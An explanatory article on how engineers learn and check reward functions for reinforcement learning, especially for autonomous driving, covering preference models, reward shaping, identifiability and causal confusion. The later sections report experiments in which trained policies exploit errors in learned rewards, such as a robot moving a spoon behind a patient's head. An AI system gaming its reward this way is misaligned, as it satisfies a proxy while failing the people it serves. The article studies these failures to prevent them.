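# How to check a learned reward function when the true utility is unknown

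## What is a learned reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the system takes. In many games, the score can serve as the reward function. Most tasks in the physical world have no such score, so engineers either write a reward function themselves or fit one to data from people. A function fitted this way is called a learned reward function. The data can be recordings of people doing the task, judgements about which of two attempts went better, or ratings of single steps. Learned reward functions suit tasks such as driving, where people recognise good behaviour easily but struggle to put it into a formula.

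### Trajectories, returns and policies

A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as one drive. The state sₜ at step t might include the car's position and speed and the positions of the vehicles around it; the action aₜ might be a steering angle and a pressure on the brake. The reward function R takes a state, the action and the next state, and gives back one number. The return is the sum of those numbers along the trajectory:

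G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Many algorithms multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the discount because drives end and because it treats discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm, not as part of what a drive is worth.

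A policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in each state. Traffic is also partly random, so one policy can produce many different drives. A policy's score is its expected return, the average of G over those drives, weighted by how likely each one is. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The true utility is a score that ranks whole trajectories the way the people affected would. Training increases the return, which helps those people only to the extent that the return agrees with the true utility. In driving, nobody can write down the true utility, so engineers can't check a learned reward directly against it.

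*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a trip has three possible outcomes: a successful drive with a return of 10, a car that stays parked with a return of 0, and a drive that ends in a crash with a return of −50. In Knox and colleagues' version, the car crashes halfway through a drive that had been going well. The sizes of these returns matter as well as their order, because they determine how reliable a policy must be before driving is better than staying parked. A policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is better than staying parked. If it completes only eight in ten, its expected return is −2, and staying parked is better.

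### Why driving invites learning

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a driving reward should cover: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects outside the car, such as those on cyclists and the climate. Anyone who writes the reward by hand has to measure each attribute and combine the measurements into a single number, and both steps are harder than they look.

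The obvious measure of the car's progress is the share of the route it has covered. Under that measure, a policy that always stops exactly halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. The authors would much rather have the service that cancels for their own commutes. Legal penalties come in different units, such as fines, hours lost in court and time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. Comfort is even vaguer. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the driver had seen the hazard and the situation was safe, and a survey after every ride would be biased and annoying.

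Most designers then take a weighted sum of the attributes. A sum may be the wrong form, for instance if success requires both reaching the destination and not hitting anything on the way. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for weights, and note that some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation prices small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which it put at $11.6 million in 2020. Other outcomes would need new estimates of what people are willing to pay.

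It is also unclear whose willingness to pay should count. The stakeholders include passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and people who live along the road, and they weigh a late arrival against a close pass differently. The right weights may also change between regions, or between settings for the same car. According to Knox and colleagues, designers might ideally need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

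Learning the reward function can avoid some of this difficulty, because a person who cannot say how many minutes of delay a smoother ride is worth can still drive sensibly or say which of two drives was better.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded demonstrations by an expert and searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) explains that many reward functions fit the same expert. In the extreme case, a reward of zero at every step fits any expert driver, because it makes all driving equally good. Methods must therefore choose among the candidates, commonly by favouring rewards whose optimal policies spread their probability widely over the available actions. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires someone who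 can perform the task, which is not a problem for driving but is for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one.

Pairwise comparisons require less effort from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to large neural networks. The system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, rates the two as equal, or declines to compare them. The system fits a neural network reward function to the answers collected so far while training the policy on the current estimate. As the policy improves, the person compares new clips of its behaviour.

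To turn answers into a reward function, the system needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In the textbook account in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score allows the score to be any number, positive or negative. For two clips A and B the score is the sum of the learned rewards along the clip, which gives

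P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Fitting adjusts the reward function to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each answer people chose, added up over all the comparisons. A confident but wrong prediction therefore adds a lot to the loss.

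The plain formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises both sums equally when the clips have equal length. Comparisons therefore can't determine the constant, so they set the average learned reward to zero by convention. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, their system learned most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. About an hour was enough for some behaviours that had no existing reward function, such as driving with the flow of traffic in a game.

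In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to more realistic driving in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator. They learned rewards from preferences and used them to train policies that raced in recognisably different styles. The styles were more distinct when they replaced the cross-entropy loss with one they designed. The same kind of preference data can therefore produce different driving, depending on how the loss treats disagreement between the model and the person.

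With ratings, a person labels individual time steps and ordinary regression fits the reward function to the labels. This is mathematically the simplest of the methods, but people have to give absolute numbers, and Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily. A rater who scores a single moment of a drive may also struggle to judge how much that moment contributed to an outcome several minutes later.

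All of these methods leave some choices to the designer. Knox and colleagues note that reward learning has traditionally assumed a weighted sum of attributes chosen in advance, so only the weights are learned from the data. Neural networks could learn the relevant features too, but the resulting function may be too complicated to inspect by eye.

### How driving systems obtain rewards in 2025 and 2026

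Many recent driving systems consist of a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. The network first learns to imitate human drivers. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in a stage called post-training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) surveys the rewards developers use at this stage.

Written rules are still widely used, and they turn collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and smoothness into numbers. Some developers use a benchmark's own score as the reward. A popular choice is the Predictive Driver Model Score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving scenes. An extended version also covers behavior such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. These rules take few resources and are easy to reproduce, but according to Yang and colleagues they often miss the social side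 of driving, such as whether a lane change looks natural or whether the car gives way at the right moment.

Learned reward models are meant to fill that gap. Several are vision-language models, networks that take in both images and text and can therefore assess a scene in roughly the terms a person would use. DriveCritic, for example, is a vision-language evaluator trained on pairwise human preferences. Not every learned reward model adds new human judgement. IRL-VLA learns its reward model from scores produced by the extended NAVSIM metric, so the model is a fast approximation of a written rule. Other developers skip the reward function and train the policy directly on preference pairs, which leaves no separate reward to examine.

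Many driving rewards combine learned and hand-written terms. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator while the car ahead braked without warning. They trained a small network to predict from images of the scene whether a driver's brain would respond strongly, and subtracted that prediction from the reward at each step. They wrote the other three terms by hand, for collisions, idling and the gap to the car in front. They report that the learned term improved collision avoidance. The learned term is closest to a rating of single steps, although the participants never deliberately rated anything and probably couldn't control their responses. Yang and colleagues observe that developers usually tune the weights in such mixtures by hand,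 so the behaviour of a reward with a learned component may still depend heavily on a few numbers that people chose.

### Why different rewards can yield the same optimal policies

Two reward functions can assign different rewards at every step of a drive and still make the same policies optimal. The simplest case is a change of scale. Doubling every reward in the three-drive example gives returns of 20, 0 and −100 but does not change how any two policies compare.

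A less obvious case comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding reward for behaviour thought to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Designers do this because much of the worth of a drive becomes clear only at its end, which gives a learning algorithm little to go on in the meantime. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that does no harm to the optimal policies. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives a number to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to each step's reward:

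R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof works by cancellation. Without discounting, the first step adds Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) to the return and the next adds Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂), so Φ(s₂) cancels, as does every other potential in the middle of the drive. The terms still cancel with discounting because both terms in each pair are multiplied by the same power of γ. In an episode that never ends, only −Φ(s₁) remains. This depends only on where the car started, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same constant, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) proved the stronger result that, in endless episodes, shaping of this form preserves the whole ranking of probability distributions over trajectories, provided that they share the same distribution of starting states.

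But drives end, and the potential of the last state then remains in the sum. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term, γⁿΦ(sₙ) for a drive of n steps, as the one that can change the optimal policy. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes this term. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes episodes that a time limit cuts short.

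Suppose each of the three drives is a 10 km trip, there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left, so it starts at −10. If the potential is zero at every ending, each drive's return rises by exactly 10, to 20 for success, 10 for the parked car and −40 for the crash. The policy that succeeds eight times in ten now has an expected return of 8, which is still 2 less than staying parked.

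Now suppose the designer forgets about the endings. The successful drive still gains 10, but the crash at the halfway point gains only 5 and the parked car gains nothing, which makes the returns 20, −45 and 0. The same risky policy, which crashes on one trip in five, now has an expected return of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−45) = 7, so it beats staying parked even though the order of the three drives has not changed.

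Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to a reward function other than positive rescaling and potential-based shaping may make a worse policy optimal. For example, a plain bonus for staying near the centre of the lane is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Wulfe and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a shaping term of the form above.

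This equivalence makes learned rewards ambiguous. An expert who is optimal under one reward function is optimal under all its equivalents, so we cannot tell them apart from demonstrations of optimal driving. Two teams could fit reward functions to the same drivers and get one that gives 3 for a certain lane change and another that gives −1. They could not tell from those two numbers alone whether the functions imply different optimal driving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies, and describes how combining several kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity.

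## Why can a learned driving reward not be checked against the truth?

Engineers who fit a reward function to human data need to know whether it is good enough to train a car on. Knox and colleagues argue that there is no apparent way to find out. The obvious thing to compare the learned reward with is the true utility, which nobody has written down for driving. Knox and colleagues also call it particularly unacceptable to trust the learning method's output blindly in safety-critical tasks such as driving, where an error can injure or kill people.

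The true utility for driving would be hard to obtain even with more effort. If engineers could write it down, they could train on it directly and would not need to learn a reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) makes a similar point about measuring the distance between a learned reward and a known true one. Such measurements help researchers compare learning methods on test tasks, but on their own they give little insight into how accurate a learned reward is in the real world.

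Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects, and no formal account of what designers commonly do. Anecdotally, designers train policies on candidate rewards, judge the behaviour subjectively and consider what in the reward might have caused the faults they see. Knox and colleagues do not claim to have proved that evaluation is impossible, and they offer simple tests that catch some faults in reward functions.

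Official safety statistics are not an adequate substitute for the true utility. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Companies must also report every collision, and analysts sometimes use these reports to calculate miles per collision. Each figure combines distance with a count of one kind of bad event, so it covers only two of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues list for driving. The figures also depend on the safety driver, since one who takes over early will lower the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision, even though the software is the same.

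### Experiments with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well a reward-learning method works by testing it on tasks that already have a reward. They hide this benchmark reward from the method, train a policy on the reward it learns, and then score the policy with the benchmark reward. Christiano and colleagues did this on simulated robots and Atari games. For new behaviours with no benchmark reward, they could only describe the goal in words, ask a person to judge the result and publish videos. They noted that these are the cases where their method would be useful in practice.

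The benchmark reward often supplies the training data as well. In some runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that picked whichever clip had the higher benchmark reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) also used a benchmark reward to generate comparisons, hid it during learning, and then used it to score the resulting policies.

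Success in such experiments is a reason to take a method seriously, but it does not show that a particular driving reward is right. Simulated judges usually follow the rule the learning method assumes, and people may not. The benchmark rewards are also much simpler than the utility of a drive. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, they were formulas built from distances, positions and velocities. No such formula accounts for a frightened passenger or a cyclist passed too closely.

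A high score does not show that the method recovered the benchmark reward, because on some tasks policies trained on human answers scored higher than policies trained on the benchmark reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human answers may have produced a better-shaped reward that was easier to learn from.

### What held-out answers can test

Engineers can also test a reward function without knowing the true utility. They set aside some of the human answers, fit the function to the rest, and check how well it predicts the answers they set aside. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward networks and held out about 37% of the data for each. They adjusted the fitting to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A much larger gap would suggest that the network had memorised its training data.

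Held-out answers, however, usually come from the same people judging similar clips in similar situations. Michaud and colleagues show how a reward can fit familiar situations for the wrong reason. They trained a reward function on data from a small grid world with a single goal block, where the agent earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The learned function closely matched the true reward in that world, but it did so by giving about 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which happens there only when the agent is standing on the block. When they added a second goal block, the function gave about 0 for reaching either one, because the other was still visible. More held-out data from the original world would not have exposed the mistake.

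The average score can also hide errors about rare events. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that an engineer holds out 10,000 comparisons, of which 10 include a crash:

| | Crash comparisons predicted correctly | Other comparisons predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 10 of 10 | 8,990 of 9,990 | 90.0% |
| Reward B | 0 of 10 | 9,020 of 9,990 | 90.2% |

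If the engineer chooses by accuracy, Reward B wins, although it ranks the crash higher every time.

The cross-entropy loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than accuracy does, but Christiano and colleagues limited this penalty by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The model therefore never gives either answer a probability below 5%. One wrong prediction adds at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss, and ten add at most 30. If the model gave a probability of 75% to each answer people chose in the other 9,990 comparisons, those would add about 2,900.

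Engineers can fix part of this problem by staging crashes in a simulator and scoring those comparisons separately. They would then notice that Reward B ranks crashes too high. But even a perfect score would show only that a reward ranks each crash below the alternative, not whether the gap is large enough.

### Why the size of a crash penalty stays open

Muslimani and colleagues give a successful drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. With these returns, driving beats staying parked for any policy that completes more than about 83% of its trips and crashes on the rest. If a crash had a return of −5,000, the policy would have to complete more than 99.8% of its trips.

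Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can in principle estimate the difference in reward between two clips from the share of people who pick the worse one. But when the difference is 50, the model predicts that people will pick the worse clip about twice in 10²² comparisons. No dataset will ever contain enough comparisons to distinguish a difference of 50 from one of 5,000, so reward functions with either difference fit the data equally well.

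Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a more general version of this point for people who never make mistakes. In their example, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 (an average of 0.5), but worse if it is worth 9 (an average of −0.5). In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, so their answers cannot show whether the gamble is worthwhile.

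Demonstrations do not determine the penalty for crashing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from each kind of data, even when the data are unlimited. If the demonstrator is optimal, the data fit almost any reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches, as long as that reward does not make going there worthwhile. Crash-free recordings of good driving therefore show that crashing is worth avoiding, but not how large the penalty should be.

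Even demonstrations that include crashes can leave the penalty undetermined. Suppose that overtaking on a certain road succeeds 99 times in 100 and otherwise causes a crash, and that the episode ends either way. A reward function that gives 1 for success and −50 for a crash has an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49. A function that gives 0.49 for both outcomes has the same average. An expert who chooses by expected reward would behave identically under both functions, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of demonstrations on that road.

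Now suppose that rain raises the chance of a crash to 5%. With the crash penalty, the average reward for overtaking falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.55, so the car should stay in its lane. Without the penalty, overtaking is still worth 0.49. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever actions have different effects in training and in use, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can give an action any expected value in the new conditions. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as in this example, where the reward may depend on whether the car crashes.

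### A constant that comparisons cannot detect

An error in the learned reward can also rank the crash first without affecting the fit. If someone added −0.25 to the reward at every step, the predictions and the loss on the held-out answers would stay the same, because the constant cancels when the compared clips are equally long.

Whole drives are not all equally long, however, and a longer drive collects the constant more often. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that adding a constant can change the optimal policies when episodes can end after different numbers of steps. The three drives show how serious the change can be. The returns before the change are those of Muslimani and colleagues. The lengths and the constant are made up for this calculation, which is an illustration and not an experimental result:

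| Drive | Steps | Return before | Constant × steps | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 600 | 10 | −150 | −140 |
| Parked | 600 | 0 | −150 | −150 |
| Crash | 300 | −50 | −75 | −125 |

The crash now has the highest return because it ends the drive early and avoids 300 steps of −0.25. Crashing sooner would give an even higher return. For example, if a crash after 100 steps also had a return of −50 before the change, its return afterwards would be −75.

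Adding a positive constant to the reward at each step makes longer episodes more attractive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Changing the reward to +1 per step makes it best to avoid the goal forever.

Researchers choose the constant in several ways. Christiano and colleagues set the average learned reward to zero, but the result then depends on which clips are in the data. Nobody has said how a short drive should compare with a long one. Another common solution is to make every episode equally long. If the wrecked car stayed in the episode for another 300 steps at −0.25 each, its return would fall to −200 and the crash would rank last again.

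*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests continuing each episode after its end with steps that always have a reward of zero. A clip that runs past the end of a drive then includes steps to which the constant does not apply. The constant changes the total reward of that clip by less than it changes the total for a clip of uninterrupted driving, so comparing the two can reveal it. This works only if people are asked to judge footage that continues after the drive is over. In grid-world tests by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the usual preference model performed catastrophically without a fix, with both human and simulated answers.

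### How far more varied data helps

The best reply to these examples is that engineers can collect several kinds of data, using one kind to fill gaps in another. For instance, recorded drivers complete their trips, which would make no sense if crashing had the highest return. A method that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons would therefore reject the constant of −0.25.

It would not reject every harmful constant, though. With the lengths in the table, success has the highest return for any constant above −0.2. A constant of −0.18 gives returns of −98 for success, −104 for the crash and −108 for staying parked. Recordings of successful trips fit this reward, but it makes driving better than staying parked no matter how likely a crash is. To rule out this reward, the engineers would need examples of people deciding not to drive. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes make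 this choice in severe weather, but recorded drives will not normally include it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They caution that most sources from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguities, and suggest that data from several environments could help. In the overtaking example, demonstrations in the rain could separate the two rewards, which more demonstrations in dry weather could not do.

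Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity is often harmless. Engineers do not need to know which reward is the true one if all the candidates lead to the same optimal policies. In a fixed environment, this holds for most of the data sources they studied. In the grid world of Michaud and colleagues, policies trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even after the researchers changed the environment by adding an extra goal block. But Skalse and colleagues make an exception for comparisons in which people make no mistakes, and people probably make few mistakes in comparisons that involve a crash. Their results also assume unlimited data and people who behave as the learning method expects.

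A better model of how people choose could narrow the ambiguity further. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit with a clip of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far. The researchers suspect that most people would choose the second. They propose a model based on regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available.

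With unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, the learned reward provably has the same optimal policies as the true one, even when episodes differ in length. The regret model also predicted people's answers in a grid world better than the usual model did. But it assumes that people can recognise the best decision when they see it, which may be hard for an ordinary passenger watching a difficult merge.

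*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for combining feedback. It fits a single reward function to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, which record when a supervisor intervenes, such as a safety driver taking over a car. The method models separately how people produce each kind of feedback, then searches for rewards that explain all of it together. Demonstrations gave precise estimates along the expert's route but left large areas undetermined. Stops clearly identified unsafe areas, with little guidance about what to do instead.

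Baur and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks. Using all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best policies in four of the six. In a lunar landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the full combination scored 93.5, where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the benchmark reward. Part of the combination's advantage in other tasks may come from having more data. When the researchers kept the total amount of feedback constant, a single informative kind often did better than a mixture in the grid worlds, but mixtures still matched or beat any single kind in the control tasks.

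Combining types of feedback also protected against some bad data. In two of the grid worlds, the policies kept at least 90% of their performance with corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% with corrupted demonstrations. For driving, additional feedback may therefore not make up for demonstrations that the method misinterprets.

These experiments used only synthetic feedback and simulated tasks. Baur and colleagues identified the remaining errors by comparing policies and rewards with the benchmark reward for each task. An engineer who combined the same four kinds of feedback for a car would have no benchmark reward for comparison.

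## What goes wrong when a learned reward is trusted unchecked?

Michaud and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work to show how a learned reward can go wrong. In the example, a dashboard indicator comes on whenever a human driver brakes. A reward function fitted to recordings of drivers might give a positive reward for braking while the indicator is on. It would fit the recordings well because the indicator always accompanies the braking, but the driver brakes because of a pedestrian or a queue of traffic. A policy trained on this reward could earn more by braking on an empty road, since that also turns the indicator on. Michaud and colleagues expect such a policy to be unsafe.

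Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion. The learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies good behaviour, and nothing in the data separates the two. The driving example is hypothetical, but researchers have produced the error in many simulated tasks.

### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of causal confusion in reward learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their three main tasks were simulated: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the benchmark reward, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to record behaviour ranging from expert to useless. They compared every possible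 pair of 324 recordings, 52,326 pairs in all, using the benchmark reward to decide which recording was better. Finally, they fitted a neural network to those comparisons and trained a policy with the network as its reward.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the benchmark reward:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Return under learned reward | Return under benchmark reward | Success rate |
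|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards predicted almost all of the held-out comparisons correctly, yet the policies trained on them were poor. On all three tasks, the poor policy had a higher return under the learned reward than the good policy did, so the training algorithm was not the cause. If it had failed to find good behaviour, the good policy would have had the higher learned return.

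In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward had correctly ranked folding the arm below reaching the target, but none of the recordings showed an arm spinning at that speed. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which matches the distance in front of the face but keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore got a higher reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the scratching task, the last section of the arm turned in circles near the itch.

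More data helped the feeding policy, which succeeded 6% of the time with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The scratching policy never got above about 1%. Tien and colleagues also tried HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the rewards learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the benchmark reward. They attribute this to the simplicity of the benchmark reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network received directly. The quality of driving doesn't depend so heavily on any single number.

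### Irrelevant inputs, noisy answers and missing information

The benchmark reward in the reaching task depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but the network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. In the training data, fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved fast enough to get a large reward from it. Policies trained on the learned reward improved as the network received fewer irrelevant inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

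The answers in the main experiment contained no errors. Tien and colleagues then simulated people who sometimes choose the worse recording, give less weight to the beginning of a recording, or skip pairs in which both recordings are bad. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse. When the simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model, fewer than 3% of their answers were wrong, but the policies were still much worse. Some reward functions with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others fitted to less data that reached only 98.5%.

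Missing information had the largest effect. In another set of feeding runs, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe the food, but only 4.0% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the benchmark reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the learned reward needed that information. A driving reward that receives only camera images may have the same problem with a passenger's fear, which affects people's answers but does not appear in the images.

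Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with error-free answers, no irrelevant inputs and full information. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network's inputs already included the positions and forces needed to calculate this, but it had not learned to combine them. Engineers might similarly improve a learned driving reward by adding an input for near misses, although Tien and colleagues did not test driving.

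A company with years of recorded drives would probably want to learn from them without collecting more. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies this situation in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training but not during testing.

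Chen and colleagues found that the main difference between good and bad results was how often a method learned the wrong goal. On a task with a strip of lava to cross, five runs of standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Their own method, which chooses recordings expected to be especially informative and ranks them all, averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. It averaged higher than the standard method on all six tasks, but only slightly on two, and Chen and colleagues do not consider the statistical evidence especially strong.

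### How training finds the errors

Training can change the policy until its behaviour no longer resembles the data used to fit the learned reward or the held-out comparisons used to test it. In unfamiliar situations, the learned reward will be too high for some behaviour and too low for other behaviour. Training moves the policy towards behaviour with a high learned reward, so the policy tends to settle where that reward is too high.

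This happens even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 possible manoeuvres are equally good, and the learned reward for each has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the manoeuvre with the highest learned reward will be overrated by about 3.2. With only ten manoeuvres, the figure is about 1.5. The error in the top-scoring option therefore tends to grow with the number of options searched, and training a policy searches a very large number.

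Tien and colleagues measured how far training moved the policy from the original data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In the feeding task it was 4.7 for the reward with information about the food and 45.7 for the one without it. They also measured the distance between learned rewards and the benchmark reward. On the data used for fitting, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the benchmark than rewards learned from clean answers (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that policies visited during training, the noisy rewards were farther from it (0.164 against 0.130).

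Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to familiar data by training a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracting a penalty based on its output. The policies became worse, apparently because training could now exploit the errors of both networks. They also tried collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten recordings of the latest policy and updated the reward. The test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. Tien and colleagues call this test preliminary, so it does not show that repeated feedback always fails.

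### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

When a policy and a reward are learned together, the final policy can be good even if the reward is not. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. A car maker would need its reward to pass this test before using it with a new network or a better learning algorithm.

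In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Raising the total training from 1 million to 8 million steps improved the original policy, but new policies trained on the frozen reward got worse.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer training filled the comparisons with good behaviour. A reward learned from such comparisons has little useful information about the almost random behaviour of a new policy. Recordings of competent drivers could leave a similar gap, because a new policy would start by swerving in ways those drivers never do. The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the test in small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

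In one of those grid worlds, however, the frozen reward sometimes failed. The world has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns its reward by staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely went outside, so the learned reward there was mostly guesswork and was sometimes higher than anything inside. Some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks fixed this, because a high value that appears by chance in one network usually doesn't appear in the others. With the average as the reward, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Using five networks instead of one made almost no difference to the original policies, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed the problem.

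### Results from 2026

Most of this earlier work used small networks fitted to a single task. Many newer reward models for robots are large vision-language models, which score a video of the robot against a written instruction and work across many tasks. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, analysed three leading models and found that they gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. They blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data, because developers often filter out failures or do not release them. Adding even a modest amount of such data improved agreement with people. Driving data probably have the same shortage, because crashes are rare.

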